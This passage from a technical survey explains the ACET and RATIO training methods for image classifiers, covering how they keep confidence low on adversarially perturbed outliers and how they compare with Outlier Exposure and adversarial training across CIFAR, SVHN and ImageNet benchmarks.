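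The number of pixels makes this worse. Suppose a ten-class network gives a uniform prediction, with all logits at 0, on a noise image whose 3,072 pixel values lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose also that the first logit has a slope of 0.01 in some pixel values and −0.01 in the rest, while the other nine logits stay at 0. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.3 in the direction that raises the first logit increases it by 0.3 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 9.2, and the confidence goes from 10% to 99.9%.

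If the shifts of 0.3 instead have random signs, most of their effects cancel. The first logit typically moves by only 0.3 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.17, which gives a confidence of at most about 12%. Almost every neighbour found by random sampling would therefore have low confidence, and training on such samples does very little to reduce the slope that the attacker uses. The attacker moves the logit about 55 times as far as random signs typically do. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it is larger for larger images.

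### The objective

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf had shown that no fixed rescaling of the logits removes overconfidence far from the data. They considered using a separate generative model to estimate how typical an input is, or changing the classifier's training. They chose to change the training because other researchers had just found that generative models can also rate outliers as highly typical.

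Their method, ACET, replaces the loss at each outlier with the largest loss in the perturbation ball around it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{out}}\Big[\max_{u \in B_\infty(z,\epsilon)} L_{\text{out}}(u)\Big].$$

When $\epsilon = 0$, the ball contains only the outlier and the objective is CEDA's. When $L_{\text{out}}$ is the log-confidence, the inner maximisation is the attack on outliers described earlier, so training lowers the confidence that the attacker tries to raise.

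If the loss were linear across the ball, the inner maximum would have a closed form:

$$\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{out}}(u) = L_{\text{out}}(z) + \epsilon\, \|\nabla L_{\text{out}}(z)\|_1.$$

To a first approximation, the worst point shifts every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, so ACET adds a penalty on the slope of the loss, summed over all pixel values. Random sampling misses this penalty in the example above. A real network is not linear within a ball of this size, so ACET searches for the worst point with PGD.

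ACET's training objective resembles the min-max problem of adversarial training, but ACET perturbs only the outliers and trains on unmodified familiar images. The classifier therefore does not have to keep its prediction constant around familiar images, a requirement that usually lowers accuracy.

ACET requires that the balls around outliers contain no familiar images. If one did, the inner maximisation could land on it, and the two terms of the objective would push the confidence there in opposite directions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf used noise as outliers because the balls around noise images almost never contain familiar images. Even after PGD had changed their noise images to raise the confidence, the images showed no structure resembling a digit or an object.

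### The algorithm

One training step works as follows:

1. Fill half of the batch with labelled images and the other half with noise. To make a noise image, either shuffle the pixels of a training image or draw every pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Blur each noise image with a Gaussian filter, which turns the pixel-by-pixel speckle into larger blobs. Blurring averages neighbouring values and so reduces the contrast, which a rescaling then restores to the full range.
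3. Starting from each noise image $z$, take 40 PGD steps of size 0.0075 to raise $L_{\text{out}}$ within an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3.
4. Keep the point $u^*$ with the largest loss.
5. Compute the gradient of the full objective with respect to the weights, using the labelled images and the points $u^*$ in place of the noise images, and update the weights.

The last step treats $u^*$ as fixed, although changing the weights would also move the worst point. This is valid if $u^*$ is the maximum. A small move away from the maximum within the ball brings no first-order gain, so the shift in the worst point does not affect the gradient. If PGD has stopped well short of the maximum, the update lowers the loss where it stopped but may not lower it at a worse point.

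Forty steps of 0.0075 add up to exactly 0.3, so a pixel value can reach the edge of the ball only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. One step in the wrong direction leaves it 0.015 short. Later versions used larger steps relative to the radius. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained ACET networks in 2020, they also took 40 steps but set the step size to $2\epsilon/41$, which lets a pixel value travel nearly twice the radius.

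A radius of 0.3 is large, about 77 of the 255 steps between black and white. These settings follow the May 2019 version of the paper. In another version, the radius is 0.1 for colour images and the penalty is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the original penalty as the log-confidence, as do Augustin and colleagues.

CEDA needs one forward and backward pass over the batch per training step. ACET's search adds 40 more over the noise half, so each step takes about 21 times as much computation. Standard adversarial training with the same number of PGD steps would perturb the whole batch and take about twice as much computation as ACET.

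### Results on attacked noise

The 2019 experiment trained a plain, a CEDA and an ACET network on each of four datasets. The MNIST networks used LeNet, a small convolutional architecture, and the others used a residual architecture. All methods kept the same settings for every test set, and no test set served as training data. The attack on noise used 200 PGD steps within a radius of 0.3.

| Trained on | Method | Test error | Confidence on noise | Confidence on attacked noise | AUC, attacked noise |
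|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain | 0.51% | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | CEDA | 0.74% | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.998 |
| MNIST | ACET | 0.66% | 0.100 | 0.162 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | Plain | 3.53% | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| SVHN | CEDA | 3.50% | 0.100 | 0.946 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | ACET | 3.52% | 0.100 | 0.101 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 8.87% | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-10 | CEDA | 8.87% | 0.100 | 0.985 | 0.032 |
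| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 8.44% | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 31.97% | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CEDA | 32.74% | 0.010 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 32.24% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.998 |

The confidences in the table are averages over the noise images. Without an attacker, CEDA and ACET both reach the lowest possible confidence on noise. Under attack, CEDA does almost no better than plain training on the three colour datasets, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 is slightly lower. ACET keeps the confidence close to the minimum even then. Test errors differ by less than one percentage point within each dataset, and ACET has the lowest on CIFAR-10.

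On MNIST, CEDA resisted the attack as well as ACET did, but the attack may have been too weak to test CEDA's robustness. When Bitterwolf and colleagues later attacked CEDA networks trained on web photographs, they also started the search from points that had fooled other networks. Without these extra starting points, CEDA looked much more robust than it was.

On CIFAR-100, the attack either drove the confidence on a noise image to 100% or did not raise it at all. Judging by the average confidences, it succeeded on about 98.5% of the images against CEDA and 0.3% against ACET. A failure could mean either that the ball contains no high-confidence point or that gradient masking kept the attack from finding one, so the worst-case AUC may be lower than 0.998. Other researchers later tested ACET with stronger attacks.

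### Results on other images

The networks saw only noise as outliers during training, so tests on photographs and letters show how far the effect carries over.

| Trained on | Test outliers | AUC, plain | AUC, CEDA | AUC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pictures of clothing | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | Classroom photographs | 0.945 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
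| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classroom photographs | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.710 | 0.874 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.720 |

Digit classifiers trained with ACET improved on every image test set. The MNIST network trained with ACET averaged 10.1% confidence on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, against 49.2% for the plain network. The ACET network's highest confidence on any of these photographs was 40.4%, while the plain network's was 99.6%.

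Letters are a harder test because a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1, so a classifier should not score perfectly on them. Among the letters a to d, those that received the highest confidence did resemble digits. But ACET's average confidence on all letters was 75.2%, only a little below the 82.1% of plain training.

ACET improved the CIFAR-10 classifier only on house numbers. The classifier's average confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 76.4% with or without ACET, and ACET made it slightly worse at telling classroom photographs from CIFAR-10 images. House numbers are mostly smooth patches of colour, so they probably have more in common with blurred noise than other photographs do. Low confidence around noise evidently did not extend to images with the textures and objects of real photographs. Outlier Exposure, which used web photographs as training outliers, had improved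 detection of CIFAR-100 images, though for a different network.

### A side effect on adversarial examples

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf also tested whether confidence could reveal adversarial examples made from familiar images. The attack took 80 PGD steps and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. ACET's training had not included altered familiar images, but it still lowered the confidence on them. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on the attacked images was 100% with the plain network and 63.3% with ACET, and the AUC for separating unaltered from attacked images rose from 0.034 to 0.512. CEDA did not help, with an AUC of 0.014.

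An AUC of 0.512 is about as good as guessing, so this is not a usable detector. It is still a large improvement on the plain network, which nearly always gave the attacked images more confidence than the unaltered ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ACET rejected 41% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and the plain network rejected none. The effect varied with the dataset, with an AUC of 0.778 for house numbers but only 0.267 for CIFAR-100.

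The paper calls this improvement somewhat unexpected, since ACET lowers confidence far from the data while adversarial examples lie close to real images. One possible reason is that adversarial examples still count as outliers because they contain patterns that natural images do not. If so, a network that has learned to ignore such patterns in noise may also react less to them in a photograph.

### High confidence outside the trained balls

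ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem about scaled inputs applies to them. When Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf repeated the scaling experiment on ACET networks, confidence again always reached 99.9% at a large enough scaling factor. The table gives the median of that factor and the share of images with more than 95% confidence after clipping.

| Trained on | Median factor, plain | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, plain | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
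|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Training on balls around noise affects the network well beyond those balls. On MNIST the factor became too large to have practical meaning. On CIFAR-100 it did not change, but none of the clipped images remained overconfident.

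The exception is the house-number network, which had an AUC of 1.000 on attacked noise but was fooled by half of the clipped images. Multiplying a uniform noise image by 49.8 and clipping it sets about 98% of its pixel values to the maximum, which leaves a nearly white image with scattered specks. This image is valid and obviously contains no house number. But an attacker would have to change many of the original noise values by far more than 0.3 to produce it, so the attack on noise could not have found it.

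Hein told CVPR Daily, a magazine of the 2019 conference where the paper appeared, that ACET reduces overconfidence but that the problem persists asymptotically. He thought the next step was to modify the networks so that their confidence is provably uniform far from the data.

The attack on noise was also narrow in that it started from the same kind of noise as the training and used the same radius, so it could not show how ACET would perform on a different kind of ball. It did test whether 40 steps had been enough for training, because it took five times as many.

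### From noise to photographs

Meinke and Hein report such a test in an appendix to their 2019 paper. They trained one set of ACET networks on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images and another on uniform noise with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. Then they attacked 200 uniform noise images with 500 PGD steps and 50 random restarts each.

The attack used a Mahalanobis distance, under which a change of a given size in pixel space counts as larger along directions in which the training images vary less. The balls were the regions where Meinke and Hein's own method, CCU, provably has low confidence. They were large enough that some attacked images were quite far from the original noise, but none contained a training or test image.

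The CIFAR-10 results, as AUC in percent, were:

| Test outliers | Plain | Outlier Exposure | ACET, photographs | ACET, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.8 | 98.8 | 93.7 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| Classroom photographs | 91.9 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| Blurred noise | 96.5 | 97.3 | 94.8 | 91.2 |
| Uniform noise | 96.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Uniform noise, attacked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 35.9 |

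Outlier Exposure was the best of the four on photographs, but attacks on noise produced an image on which the classifier was more confident than on the median familiar image every time. Using varied real images for training therefore does not remove the weakness of sampled outliers.

ACET trained on noise did much worse under this attack than ACET trained on photographs, even though the attack started from noise. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the attack succeeded on 64.5% of the noise images against the noise-trained network and on none against the photograph-trained one. The rates were 95.5% and 3.0% for house-number classifiers, and 96.5% and 3.5% for CIFAR-100 classifiers. Both versions resisted every attempt only on MNIST and pictures of clothing.

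Meinke and Hein attribute the failure to the shape of the balls, since the large Mahalanobis balls overlap little with the $\ell_\infty$ balls used in training. Their explanation supports the concern about the original test, because near-perfect results for one kind of ball are weak evidence about another. It does not fully explain why the photograph-trained networks held up. A plausible reason is that photographs are so varied that the balls around them cover many more of the directions in which an attacker can move.

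On unaltered outliers, training on photographs also gave the CIFAR-10 network a higher AUC than training on uniform noise, by 10.9 percentage points on house numbers and 1.6 on CIFAR-100 images. But the CIFAR-100 network did better on house numbers when trained with uniform noise, with an AUC of 84.6% against 73.9% with photographs.

Meinke and Hein did not blur the noise, so their noise-trained networks were not exact copies of the 2019 ones, and this may matter a good deal. Training on blurred noise had raised the CIFAR-10 AUC on house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%. Training on uniform noise produced 82.8%, compared with the plain network's 95.8%. The network trained on uniform noise was also worse than the plain one at rejecting blurred noise.

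The ACET network trained on photographs also scored slightly below the plain network on each set of unaltered photographs in the table, and far below Outlier Exposure. Training on photographs instead of noise made ACET more robust, but the network lost the benefit that the same photographs brought in Outlier Exposure, which trains without an attacker.

Part of the trouble may come from the log-confidence penalty, whose gradient shrinks as confidence rises. PGD searches for the most confident point in the ball, where this gradient is smallest. The choice of penalty should therefore matter more for ACET than for CEDA, which trains on unperturbed outliers. Augustin and colleagues found the log-confidence harder to optimise and replaced it with the cross-entropy.

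Bitterwolf and colleagues made the same change and reported that it improved ACET, as did training on web photographs instead of blurred noise. They also introduced the attack gradually, training for two epochs on familiar images alone and four on unaltered outliers before using the full objective. With a much smaller radius of 0.01, their CIFAR-10 network had an AUC of 90.7% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, compared with 84.3% for plain training and 92.4% for Outlier Exposure. ACET could therefore keep most of the benefit of photographic outliers, although Augustin and colleagues still found ACET difficult to train on them.

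## 2020: RATIO, adversarial training on familiar inputs and outliers together

ACET keeps confidence low around outliers, but it trains on unaltered familiar images, so an attacker can often still change the label the classifier gives them. Ordinary adversarial training makes those labels harder to change but doesn't include outliers. In 2020, Augustin, Meinke and Hein combined the two in one objective, RATIO, which was also easier to train than ACET.

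### The objective

RATIO trains on the worst point in a ball around every image, familiar or not:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{in}}\Big[\max_{u \in B_2(x,\epsilon_i)} L\big(e_y, p(u)\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{out}}\Big[\max_{u \in B_2(z,\epsilon_o)} L\big(\mathbf{1}/K, p(u)\big)\Big].$$

Both terms use the cross-entropy between a target distribution $q$ and the prediction $p$:

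$$L(q, p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k.$$

For a familiar image, the target $e_y$ puts probability 1 on the correct class $y$, so the loss is $-\log p_y(u)$. For an outlier, the target is the uniform distribution $\mathbf{1}/K$, and the loss is the same $L_{\text{uni}}$ that Outlier Exposure uses. Augustin and colleagues leave out the minus sign when they define $L$, so minimising their version as written would push the probability of the correct class toward zero.

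Setting a radius or $\lambda$ to zero gives the earlier methods:

| Method | Radius around familiar images, $\epsilon_i$ | Radius around outliers, $\epsilon_o$ | Weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0 | none | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0 | 0 | positive |
| Adversarial training | positive | none | 0 |
| ACET | 0 | positive | positive |
| RATIO | positive | positive | positive |

The radius around familiar images, $\epsilon_i$, has to be small because a larger one usually lowers accuracy. The radius around outliers can be larger, as long as no image within it really shows one of the classes. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Augustin and colleagues saw recognisable class features appear in attacked images at an $\ell_2$ radius of about 1.0, and they doubt that training should enforce robustness beyond that.

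The two terms would conflict if the balls around a familiar image and an outlier overlapped. With radii of 0.5 and 1.0, they overlap only if the two images are less than 1.5 apart. For CIFAR images, that means a typical difference of about 7 out of 255 per pixel value. Two unrelated photographs are rarely that similar.

Augustin and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as the ratio of outliers to familiar images that the classifier will receive in use. If one input in five is an outlier, $\lambda$ should be 0.25. Their CIFAR and house-number batches contained equal numbers of the two, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Bitterwolf and colleagues later proved a formula for the optimal prediction, which supports this interpretation when both radii are zero. The proof does not cover the inner maximisations, so for RATIO the interpretation is only approximate.

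### How the training works

On CIFAR-10, one training step of RATIO works as follows:

1. Draw 128 labelled images and 128 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. For each labelled image $x$, take 7 PGD steps of size 0.1 within an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.25 or 0.5 to raise the margin $\max_{k \ne y} f_k(u) - f_y(u)$.
3. For each outlier, take between 20 and 40 PGD steps of size 0.1 within an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.0 to raise the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution.
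4. Keep the point with the highest loss from each search, and update the weights using the gradient of the cross-entropy objective at these points.

The margin in the second step is positive exactly when the network misclassifies $u$. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 3 − 5 = −2. Augustin and colleagues found that with only seven steps, raising the margin led to a higher cross-entropy than raising the cross-entropy directly.

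With seven PGD steps, adversarial training needs 8 forward and backward passes over 128 images for each training step. RATIO needs 29 to 49, about four to six times as many, and most of them are for the outliers.

The classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were 50-layer residual networks (ResNet-50), trained for 220 epochs. Those for house numbers were smaller ResNet-18 networks, trained for 100 epochs. On Restricted ImageNet, the radii were 1.75 or 3.5 for familiar images and 7.0 for outliers, which came from the remaining ImageNet classes. These radii are seven times those used for CIFAR. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, and √49 = 7, so the larger radii let an attacker shift every value by the same amount as on CIFAR.

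Augustin and colleagues chose when to stop training by checking robust accuracy on the test set, which can make results look slightly too good. But this probably helped adversarial training more than RATIO, because the robustness of adversarially trained networks fell in the last epochs, while RATIO's was highest at the end.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The names below include $\epsilon_i$, the radius used around familiar images, so RATIO-0.25 used a radius of 0.25. For robust accuracy, AutoAttack used an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. The last three columns average over six sets of test outliers: house numbers, CIFAR-100, ImageNet photographs without the CIFAR-10 classes, classrooms, blurred noise and uniform noise. For the adversarial AUC, Auto-PGD searched a ball of radius 1.0 around each outlier, with 100 steps and five restarts. All figures are percentages.

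| Method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Confidence on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 | 31.9 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 | 39.1 |
| Adversarial training-0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Adversarial training-0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 | 55.2 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 | 31.9 |
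| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 | 33.9 |

Outlier Exposure detects unaltered outliers best, but its AUC falls from 96.5% to 8.7% under attack. RATIO-0.25's AUC is 1.5 percentage points lower on unaltered outliers but falls only to 84.3% under attack. RATIO-0.25 has the same robust accuracy as adversarial training with twice the radius and is 2.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. Augustin and colleagues recommend this version for CIFAR-10, although plain training is 2.6 points more accurate on unaltered images.

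RATIO-0.5 is more robust than adversarial training with the same radius, and the lead grows under stronger attacks. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0, robust accuracy is 44.1% for RATIO-0.5 and 38.2% for adversarial training. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255, which neither method used in training, the figures are 37.7% and 30.6%. RATIO-0.5 also does better than TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy and robustness. TRADES has an accuracy of 90.9%, a robust accuracy of 71.0% and an adversarial AUC of 56.6%.

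The paper also compared RATIO with JEM-0, a classifier that also works as a generative model. JEM-0 usually assigned higher confidence to uniform noise than to CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUC of 11.8%, although its developers had reported that it does not classify nonsensical images with confidence. Its average AUC over all six outlier sets was 75.0% before the attack and 14.6% after it.

The adversarial AUC depends strongly on the kind of outlier:

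| Test outliers | Outlier Exposure | Adversarial training-0.5 | ACET | RATIO-0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.6 | 62.0 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.7 | 48.5 | 69.9 | 73.0 |
| Other ImageNet photographs | 1.5 | 51.1 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| Classroom photographs | 4.0 | 52.8 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| Blurred noise | 0.0 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 89.4 |
| Uniform noise | 43.1 | 62.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

Uniform noise raises the average of all four methods and accounts for most of Outlier Exposure's 8.7%. On the four sets of photographs alone, the averages are 2.2% for Outlier Exposure, 76.7% for ACET and 79.2% for RATIO-0.25.

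RATIO does not improve detection of unaltered near outliers. On CIFAR-100 images, the AUC is 91.6% for both plain training and RATIO-0.25, and 91.4% for Outlier Exposure. RATIO helps when an attacker alters these images, because the AUC then falls to 73.0% instead of zero.

The attack behind these adversarial AUCs used the same norm and radius as RATIO's training. Other researchers later attacked RATIO in other ways.

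### House numbers, Restricted ImageNet and CIFAR-100

RATIO also worked well on house numbers and Restricted ImageNet but much less well on CIFAR-100. For Restricted ImageNet, the attack radius was 3.5 for robust accuracy and 7.0 for outliers.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Plain | 97.3 | 0.9 | 96.9 | 8.5 |
| SVHN | Outlier Exposure | 97.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 | 18.2 |
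| SVHN | ACET | 97.8 | 28.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| SVHN | Adversarial training-0.25 | 96.7 | 63.0 | 97.0 | 48.3 |
| SVHN | RATIO-0.25 | 96.8 | 64.8 | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Plain | 96.6 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Outlier Exposure | 97.2 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 1.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ACET | 96.2 | 6.2 | 97.7 | 87.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial training-1.75 | 95.5 | 36.7 | 86.5 | 16.3 |
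| Restricted ImageNet | RATIO-1.75 | 95.5 | 43.0 | 97.8 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 81.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 81.4 | 0.0 | 91.9 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training-0.25 | 75.8 | 37.3 | 79.4 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | RATIO-0.25 | 74.4 | 42.4 | 86.9 | 54.5 |

On house numbers, RATIO-0.25 had an adversarial AUC of at least 99.8% on every kind of photograph and on uniform noise, but only 85.7% on blurred noise. The training outliers were web photographs, and blurred noise was perhaps the test set least like them.

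The Restricted ImageNet figures are less certain than the others. The robust accuracies are all multiples of 1/512, which suggests that the attack ran on 512 images rather than on the full test set the paper reports. If so, RATIO-3.5's lead over adversarial training with the same radius (49.2% against 47.7%) comes from eight images. The adversarial AUCs for individual outlier sets are listed under dataset names from the CIFAR experiments, and for RATIO-1.75 they average 94.1%, not the 90.6% in the paper's summary. RATIO's large lead on outliers over adversarial training does not depend on either problem.

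For CIFAR-100, the average of 54.5% hides much lower figures for photographs:

| Test outliers | RATIO-0.25, AUC | RATIO-0.25, adversarial AUC | Adversarial training-0.5, adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84.5 | 42.6 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.2 | 28.9 | 27.3 |
| Other ImageNet photographs | 81.0 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| Classroom photographs | 91.7 | 59.2 | 30.0 |
| Blurred noise | 91.1 | 67.5 | 32.6 |
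| Uniform noise | 99.6 | 97.5 | 27.9 |

On three of the four sets of photographs, RATIO's adversarial AUC is below 50%, so the classifier is usually more confident on attacked outliers than on familiar images. On CIFAR-10 and the other ImageNet photographs, RATIO is hardly better than adversarial training, which used no outliers. Even without an attacker, RATIO is worse than plain training at detecting CIFAR-10 images, with an AUC of 73.2% against 81.1%.

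With 100 classes, there are more classes an outlier might resemble, and each has only 500 training images. Part of the drop under attack may also be legitimate, because a change of size 1.0 can add real features of a class to an image that already resembles it.

### Why ACET was unstable

Augustin and colleagues could not train a working ACET network with the ResNet-50 architecture on CIFAR-10. A 20-step search often failed to find a point close to the maximum, so the network gradually became less robust. They raised the number of steps to 40 during training, but the network's average confidence on familiar test images still ended up near 10%, which is almost a uniform prediction over the ten classes.

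Switching to ResNet-18 and a shorter schedule of 100 epochs solved the problem on CIFAR-10. The ACET results for that dataset therefore come from a smaller network than the rest, so the comparison with RATIO is less exact. On CIFAR-100, training failed with both architectures, despite several choices of PGD steps and data augmentation, and the paper reports no ACET results for that dataset.

The task was much harder than in the original ACET experiments because the outliers were now photographs instead of blurred noise. Many web photographs resemble CIFAR images, so the network has to tell the two apart and also keep its prediction uniform across the classes in a ball around each web photograph. If PGD misses a point in one of those balls where the network is confident, training cannot correct it.

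RATIO used the same outlier loss and had no such failures on any dataset. Augustin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training on familiar images stabilises the process but do not explain how. Plausibly, this training makes the network's output vary more smoothly, so that PGD can still find the worst points near outliers.

### Why the two terms help each other

Augustin and colleagues give two reasons why training on outliers should make a classifier more robust on familiar images. First, the outlier term trains the network to ignore spurious features, meaning patterns that affect the prediction but do not belong to any class, and the network then ignores them in familiar images too. Second, the network trains on more images, which reduces overfitting.

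ACET's results support the first reason. ACET never trains on altered familiar images, yet its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 52.3%, compared with 0.0% for Outlier Exposure. The second reason is harder to judge from these experiments, because RATIO's batches were twice as large as those of adversarial training.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, provide a better test. The adversarial form of their method, OAT, has the same objective as RATIO, which they call "practically identical". They kept the batch size and the number of training steps fixed, so outliers replaced half of the familiar images in each batch. They used $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a radius of about 8/255.

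| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | Under PGD | Under a margin attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 87.5 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 48.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | OAT | 86.6 | 56.8 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 61.4 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 22.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | OAT | 61.5 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 25.4 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Adversarial training | 82.8 | 48.8 | 48.9 | 48.3 |
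| Ten ImageNet classes | OAT | 81.9 | 59.0 | 54.7 | 53.8 |

Robust accuracy rose on every dataset even though the network was trained on fewer familiar images, so the extra images in RATIO's batches cannot be the whole explanation. But the gain on CIFAR-10 is 6.9 percentage points under PGD and only 1.7 under AutoAttack. OAT seems to make the network more robust and also make PGD less effective. When Lee, Park and colleagues gave the outliers more weight, robustness to PGD rose further but robustness to the margin attack fell.

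RATIO-0.5 gained more under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a gain of 2.9 percentage points over adversarial training. It used a different norm, larger batches and the margin in its own search around familiar images, any of which may account for the difference.

Lee, Park and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical model with two classes. Each image has one robust feature, which an attacker can hardly change, and many non-robust features, which are easy to change. Outliers share the non-robust features but not the robust one. Write $\eta$ for the strength of the non-robust features and $s$ for the amount by which the attack shifts them. When the classifier trains on attacked outliers with a uniform target, the expected gradients on its weights are approximately

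$$\frac{s}{2} \;\text{ for the robust feature, and }\; \frac{\eta + s}{2} \;\text{ for each non-robust feature.}$$

Training subtracts these gradients, so both kinds of weight shrink, but the weights on the non-robust features shrink faster (three times as fast when $\eta = 1$ and $s = 0.5$). Training on familiar images keeps the robust weight from disappearing. The model has a linear classifier on fixed features, and one of its premises is that outliers share the non-robust features.

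That assumption has some experimental support. Using house numbers, pictures of characters from *The Simpsons* or photographs of fashion products as outliers made CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust, by about three percentage points under PGD but only 0.6 to 1.1 under the margin attack. For a classifier of ten ImageNet classes, photographs of places raised accuracy under the margin attack from 48.9% to 56.2%, while computer-generated images of objects without backgrounds raised it to 53.8%. Outliers can therefore help without resembling the classes, but complex natural photographs help more.

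There is also evidence that training on outliers reduces overfitting. In an experiment without attacks, Lee, Park and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones. A plain network memorised the random labels, while one that also trained on outliers kept a high training error. Outliers improved ordinary accuracy most when there was little training data. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, adding web photographs as outliers raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.5%, but with the full training set, accuracy rose only from 94.5% to 95.2%.

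Adversarial training on familiar images also helps with outliers, but the benefit is smaller. On house numbers, where both methods used the same architecture, the average adversarial AUC rose from 96.0% with ACET to 97.5% with RATIO. Almost all of the gain came from blurred noise, where the AUC rose from 76.8% to 85.7%, because ACET was already near 100% on everything else. On Restricted ImageNet, again with the same architecture, the average rose from 87.5% to 90.6%.

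### Too little confidence on familiar images

A classifier is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% of its labels are correct. The usual measure of the deviation is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ images into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \big| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \big|.$$

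If every image lands in a bin with 95% accuracy and 70% mean confidence, the error is 25%.

Directly after training, RATIO-0.25 had an error of 26.1% on CIFAR-10.1, a new, separately collected test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The error was 31.5% for ACET, 14.1% for Outlier Exposure and 2.0% for adversarial training-0.5. All the methods that train on outliers were underconfident.

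Augustin and colleagues attribute this to the mix of training images. The objective favors predictions that are right on average over familiar images and outliers together. Where the two overlap, the formula from Bitterwolf and colleagues gives a weighted average of the class probabilities and the uniform distribution.

On the CIFAR-10 test set, where RATIO-0.25 has 93.5% accuracy, its calibration error was 20.0%, which means a mean confidence of roughly 73.5%. Suppose an ideal ten-class classifier would be 93.5% confident on each familiar image. The formula then requires

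$$0.735 = 0.935\, p(\text{in}|x) + 0.1\,\big(1 - p(\text{in}|x)\big),$$

so $p(\text{in}|x) \approx 0.76$. In other words, the network behaves as if about a quarter of the images that look like CIFAR-10 photographs were outliers. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula leaves out the perturbation balls, which probably increase the overlap.

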